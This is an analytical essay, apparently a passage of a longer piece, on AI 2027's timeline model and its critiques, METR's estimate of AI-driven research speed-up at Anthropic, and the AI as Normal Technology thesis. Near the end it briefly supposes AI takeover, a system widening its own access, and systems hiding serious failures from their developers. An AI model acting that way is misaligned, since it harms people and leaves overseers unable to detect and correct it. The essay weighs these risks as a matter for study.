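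The disagreement about shutdowns is easier to test. Bentham's Bulldog cites the reaction to Chernobyl, as Carlsmith did, but Harms points out that countries kept their reactors running and are still building new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat Soares's example of the coronavirus as a wasted warning. They expect AI companies to blame any early disaster on misuse or on the AI not being clever enough.

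Harms asked Bentham's Bulldog for the smallest event that might prompt a shutdown. Bentham's Bulldog suggested the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise. Harms expects that even after an AI-made bioweapon, governments would probably close civilian projects and race each other to build superintelligence. If an AI commits a murder and governments carry on as before, Bentham's Bulldog should lower his 60% estimate. A lasting worldwide ban would instead mean that Harms and the book's authors were too pessimistic about how people respond to warnings.

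## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two long forecasts tested by critics and events

Forecasts with dates are easier to check than arguments about shutdowns, which nobody can settle until an AI system does something frightening. In April 2025 two groups published long, opposing arguments about AI, and readers can now compare both with twenty months of events.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. It has two endings, one where people slow development down and one where companies and countries race. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay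 in control of it.

A story as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks a detailed story is useful even if it is improbable. The date in the title is also easy to misread. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive later.

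### How the timeline model worked

The scenario came with a model for forecasting when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task their best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended a trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had timed people on a set of tasks and checked which ones AI could do. If an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take people an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour.

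The model started with a time horizon of 15 minutes, which took 4.5 months to double. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which a system would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and a co-author chose a month and a half. The forecasters gave a large share of their probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

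4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever its starting horizon. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of a month and a half, counting a working month as 167 hours.

| Starting time horizon | Doublings get 10% shorter | Doublings stay at 4.5 months |
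|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 29 months | 45 months |
| 1 second | 39 months | 89 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 206 months |

The full model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which brings all these dates forward.

### What titotal found

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique based on reading the model's code. The main complaint was about the superexponential curve. On this curve, an AI with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, too short to do anything useful, becomes a superhuman coder in less than four years. Making the starting time horizon sixty billion times shorter delays the result by only 15 months, so the evidence about what AI could do in 2025 hardly affects the forecast. The result depends mostly on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain.

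The model also fitted the past badly. When Titotal ran it backwards, it implied that help from AI had made AI progress about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated this speedup at 3–30%.

In the second method, some of the evidence did not directly affect the forecast. This method was supposed to begin by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, to predict when AI would match the best human. But the code never used the fitted curve. The forecasters entered their own dates, which Lifland said the curve had "informed". They had also assumed that scores would eventually rise a third above the best human's. Without that assumption, the curve might never have reached the target.

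Titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, choosing between such curves requires an argument about how AI develops, and titotal thought AI 2027's arguments were thin. One of them, about companies releasing models sooner after training, actually implied slower growth.

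Titotal also made a mistake in the critique, accusing the forecasters of leaving a parameter out of their write-up. Titotal later found the parameter in a table and apologised.

### What the authors accepted

Kokotajlo and Lifland first replied that the critique was not strong enough to move their median date significantly. They later edited this to say that it might. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that fixing one bug in the code for AI's effect on research speed delayed the median by nine months. With Lifland's inputs, the first method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the group made all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group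 paid each critic $500.

In Ord and colleagues' terms, the bug was a calculation error and the disputed curve was part of the model. Both sides agreed about the bug once titotal had pointed it out, as mathematicians usually do about a false lemma, but they still disagree about the curve. The AI Futures Project now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than its original 45%. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. The group was less sure of this in its original write-up, because even a very capable AI may fail more often as tasks get longer, which would keep its horizon finite. Titotal thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite horizon at all, since an AI with a horizon of a thousand years would already be extremely powerful.

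Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "time horizon". The group measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that can do everything people can do has an unlimited time horizon. Others mean something like the number of steps in the task, and some tasks will always have too many. Under the group's definition, growth probably has to speed up eventually, but that doesn't show that it had started speeding up by 2025, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before instead of 3%.

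The corrections moved the central date by more than two years, a large change for a forecast about the next few years. But the group had mainly wanted to show that 2027 was plausible, and at 30% it still is. Voevodsky's main results also survived when he replaced a false lemma with a weaker one. He could prove that the weaker lemma was enough, however, whereas the 30% estimate depends on the same disputed curve.

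Titotal also objected to people basing life decisions on such a model, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that some decisions require a guess. Someone considering law school, for example, would pay for it now and benefit over a whole career, so ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away. This is a good reason to make a forecast, but not to trust a complicated one over a simple one.

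### The scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Most long arguments about AI risk can't be graded, so the AI Futures Project deserves credit for making claims in *AI 2027* that are precise enough to be proved wrong. The group graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and again in August.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
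| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| AI agents that are impressive but unreliable in 2025 | Broadly correct |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |

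In February the AI Futures Project concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged across categories. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. In August the group raised its estimate to 70–90%, partly because it had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. The difference between the February and August estimates therefore doesn't measure how much progress sped up.

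A faulty graph also complicated the grading. The authors had published a curve of future time horizons that looked like the model's output, but titotal pointed out that it wasn't. By February, time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that matched the scenario. Many readers had seen only the graph, which could mislead anyone who relied on it.

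### METR's estimate and the return to 2027

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The milestones in the table differ slightly, so the table shows the direction of the changes more reliably than their size.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027, in the scenario |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
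| April 2026 | Automated coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the authors of the update) |

The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November the group was forecasting the arrival of a superhuman AI *researcher*, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. This is a harder milestone than automated coding, so the forecast changed by more than the difference between the dates.

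The main reason for it was a report on Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

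The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale, its share of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

| Overall speed-up | Part due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 |
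| 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 | 2.3 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also uses 1.7, and says this puts actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The original model attributed half of progress to computing power, which did not speed up, so overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. By that rough conversion, 1.7 is ahead of the scenario and 1.3 is behind it. Whether the 2025 forecast was too slow or too fast therefore depends on which of METR's estimates is closest to the truth.

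Outsiders can't check this claim as they could check the steps of a published proof. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The claim also became broader as it spread. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-defined tasks, where AI is easiest to train and measure.

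Some separate evidence suggests that AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that in spring 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates from this that each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, progress speeds up less than researchers' output, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

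The group's own August model had given a speed-up of 1.7 by November a chance of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. Suppose a reader had been 80% confident in that model, and thought such a speed-up would be 40% likely if the model was wrong. Taking METR's estimate at face value, the reader's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 29%

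Lifland and colleagues agree that something was wrong with the model but could not work out what. They support the new dates with several other methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they seem, because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about its own staff. The group's first model predicted much slower progress once critics had corrected it, and the progress its second model predicted turned out to be too slow. AI may well automate its own research in 2027, but this record is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of the year.

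### From slow adoption to limited risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument begins with the gap between what AI can do in a test and what people use it for. Developers must turn a new method into a product, customers must learn to use it, and organisations must rearrange their work around it. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work instead of just replacing the steam engine. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

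If AI spreads slowly, its failures will appear first in limited settings, where people can notice and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. However capable a system is, it can do only what its access to money, machines and other software allows, and companies have good reasons to limit that access. They expect many jobs to turn into supervising AI. They think catastrophic misalignment is speculative, and would rather make society more resilient than keep powerful AI in a few hands.

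Critics sometimes take "normal" to mean that AI will be unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warn that readers who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood the thesis. The thesis is about how AI spreads, so neither one weak model nor the mathematical results of 2026 provide much evidence for or against it. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding *AI as Normal Technology* into a book, due in 2027.

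A better objection is that adoption may be slow in most places but fast inside AI companies, where it matters most. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or other customers to accept them. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code suggests that such a company can reorganise its work within months. If AI then speeds up the development of better AI, the rest of society may face far more capable systems before it has learned to supervise the current ones. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that even a much better model has to pass through the same slow stages before it affects the economy. That is a good answer about jobs and growth, but a weaker one about safety, which depends on people having time to correct mistakes.

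Another objection is that a catastrophe might not require widespread adoption. One badly supervised system with internet access could do great harm while most firms were still deciding whether to use AI. How much harm depends on how far the system can increase its own access, which we can't learn from the history of factories adopting electricity.

### How fast AI has spread

"AI as Normal Technology" makes fewer dated claims than AI 2027. It predicts, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear win for AI would refute this prediction, but the prediction has no deadline, so nothing that happens by a given date could confirm it. The central claim, that AI will take decades to transform the economy, has hardly been tested after twenty months.

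Revenue is some evidence about the early stages of adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could come from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5 times every year, and another starts with 10% and grows tenfold every year, their combined growth rises from 4.2 times in the first year to 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third.

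By Todd's later count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the world economy, so their very fast growth is so far compatible with a slow transformation. It can't remain so for long, because two more years of growing eightfold a year would bring the total to about 5% of today's world economy. Few technologies that people call normal have grown like that.

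Other evidence points to slower adoption. AI Futures Project notes that the personal assistants of 2025 struggled to find users, as its scenario had predicted. Its biggest error was to expect AI to become much more prominent in the public's mind. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no change. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 4–20% faster, though METR thought this was an underestimate because enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in coding in April 2026. They may be overestimating, but they also have better models and more practice than most programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would lead us to expect such a large gap between the first users and everybody else.

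### Who has forecast AI best

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When a company leader predicted something within six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

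Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Todd had also been too cautious, predicting that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. It had reached 94% by September.

This is good evidence that the superforecasters' record in other fields should not give their low estimates of AI risk extra weight. It is weaker evidence that they will keep underestimating the speed of AI progress. Their errors about revenue, benchmarks and dates probably have a common cause, such as expecting the trend of 2024 to flatten, so dozens of missed forecasts may amount to only a few independent mistakes. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Respondents to a survey for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, expected the best score on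 SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%, though they also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

The good forecasting record of AI company leaders is surprising, because they have an interest in making advanced AI sound imminent. They see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, which helps them predict next year's benchmark scores. It helps much less with predicting whether governments would respond to a disaster or whether a superhuman system would obey its makers.

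### What the record leaves untested

Nothing that has happened since April 2025 directly tests the claims about catastrophe. Neither AI 2027 nor *AI as Normal Technology* predicts a takeover before the end of 2026. Humanity's survival so far was very likely under both forecasts, so it is almost no evidence for either. AI 2027's two endings also share most of the same story, so even if every prediction about coding and revenue had come true on time, readers would not know which ending to expect.

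The record is more relevant to claims such as Carlsmith's timing premise. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people having time to learn how to control AI, and they will have less time if AI takes over AI research in 2027. A reader who accepts METR's central estimate should have less confidence in their inference from slow adoption to limited risk. How much less depends on how hard AI is to control, which METR's measurements of research speed don't cover.

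Lifland and colleagues go further and call for a pause, arguing that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Their support for the date is new, but they defend this claim mostly with the kind of argument that Carlsmith and his reviewers were already debating in 2021. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

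The next two years could provide better evidence. If AI systems do most AI research and people repeatedly catch and correct their serious failures, Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control will look much stronger, even if they were wrong about speed. AI 2027's darker ending will look more likely, even if its date is wrong, if developers keep finding that their systems hid serious failures from them.
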